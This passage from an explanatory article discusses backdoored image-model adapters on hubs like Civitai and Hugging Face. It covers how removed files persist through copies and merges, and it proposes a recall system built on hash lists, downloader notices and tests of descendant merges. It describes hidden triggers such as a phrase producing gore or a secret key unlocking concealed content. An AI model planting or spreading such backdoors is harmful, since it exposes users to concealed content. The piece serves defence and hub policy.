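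Civitai has committed to clear rules against models that produce such material and to hosting as few of them as possible. Gaussian probing could help enforce those rules for single adapters, but Suriyakumar and colleagues excluded merges and combinations of adapters from their study.

For other backdoors, general laws may be more useful than laws about AI. Somebody who plants a phishing link to steal passwords may be committing fraud, whatever technology put the link in the picture. In practice, it is hard to find the uploader and to prove that the backdoor was deliberate, since the uploader can blame a badly captioned training picture or an infected parent model.

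### What remains after a hub removes a file

Removal works best on the hub's own generator, because nobody can use an adapter's secret key there once the hub stops loading the adapter. This protects the hub from the main harm such a backdoor causes, but it doesn't affect copies on people's computers.

Civitai's ban on models of real people shows how quickly removed files can reappear. The site gave uploaders a short period of access before deleting the models, which was fair to them but also gave other users time to make copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face.

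Those users knew what they were saving, but people who archive a popular style adapter could do the same damage by accident, because the archive would preserve any backdoor in it.

Copies of the five malicious language models also remained after their removal from Hugging Face, one on Ollama and others on downloaders' computers. KIberblick advised companies to search their servers, caches and internal model collections by hash, because a search by name would miss renamed files. The same advice applies to image models, especially since November 2026, when Civitai began letting owners rename any model file.

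A hash search finds identical copies of a backdoored adapter but not merges containing it, which may outnumber the copies. Suppose 2,000 people download the adapter and ten of them publish merges containing it, each downloaded 500 times. Deleting the original from the hub affects none of those 5,000 downloaded merges. If only six of the ten publishers list the adapter as a parent, the hub can trace 3,000 of the merge downloads and has no record connecting the other 2,000 to the backdoor.

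Averaging may have disabled the backdoor in some of these merges, so the hub would need to test each one. Removing all ten at once would be quicker, but it would punish some people whose merges are harmless.

Users may never hear that a model they downloaded was removed. When Civitai announced its new appeals system in October 2026, it said the owner of a removed model would get a link to appeal, but it didn't mention warning people who had downloaded the model. Someone who later looks up the file's hash may see only "not found".

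### What a recall would need

A hub could warn people who downloaded a backdoored file if it kept a record of who they were, much as a car maker uses sales records to contact the owners of a faulty car. Some hubs have part of this information. Civitai limits how many files each user can download in a day, so it must count downloads in some form. It also shows creators who has claimed a gift link to a restricted model and lets them withdraw that person's access, although this can't delete a file from the person's computer.

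A workable recall would have several parts:

1. **A public notice that stays online.** It should give the file's full SHA-256, the affected versions, the date and the reason for removal. A hash lookup should return this notice instead of "not found".
2. **Messages to known downloaders.** The hub could write to everyone who downloaded the file while signed in, and to creators whose merges name it as a parent.
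3. **A shared list of withdrawn hashes.** Other hubs could then block identical copies. The list should also include a hash of the weights alone, so that editing a note in the header doesn't defeat it.
4. **A check in image software.** Programs such as ComfyUI could compare local files with the list. They should download the list and make the comparison on the user's own computer, so that nobody has to reveal which models they have.
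5. **Tests of descendants.** The hub should test declared merges first and then scan other adapters that resemble the withdrawn one, since some uploaders won't have named their parents.
6. **A way to correct mistakes.** A false accusation could spread to every hub that uses the list, so each entry needs evidence that somebody else can check and a route for appeal.

If a hub keeps download records, a leak could reveal who downloaded which adult models and hurt people who did nothing wrong. The hub could limit this risk by deleting the records after a fixed period, but it could then no longer warn downloaders about a backdoor discovered later. Users who download without an account would have to rely on the public notice or their software for a warning.

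How much the notice should reveal about the trigger depends on the kind of backdoor. If the phrase "high-quality" produces gore, the notice should include the phrase so that users can understand what happened and test their own merges. If the trigger is a secret key, publishing it would unlock the hidden content for everyone with a copy. The hub should then describe the hidden function in general terms and share the key only with other hubs and trusted researchers, even though ordinary users then can't test their own merges.
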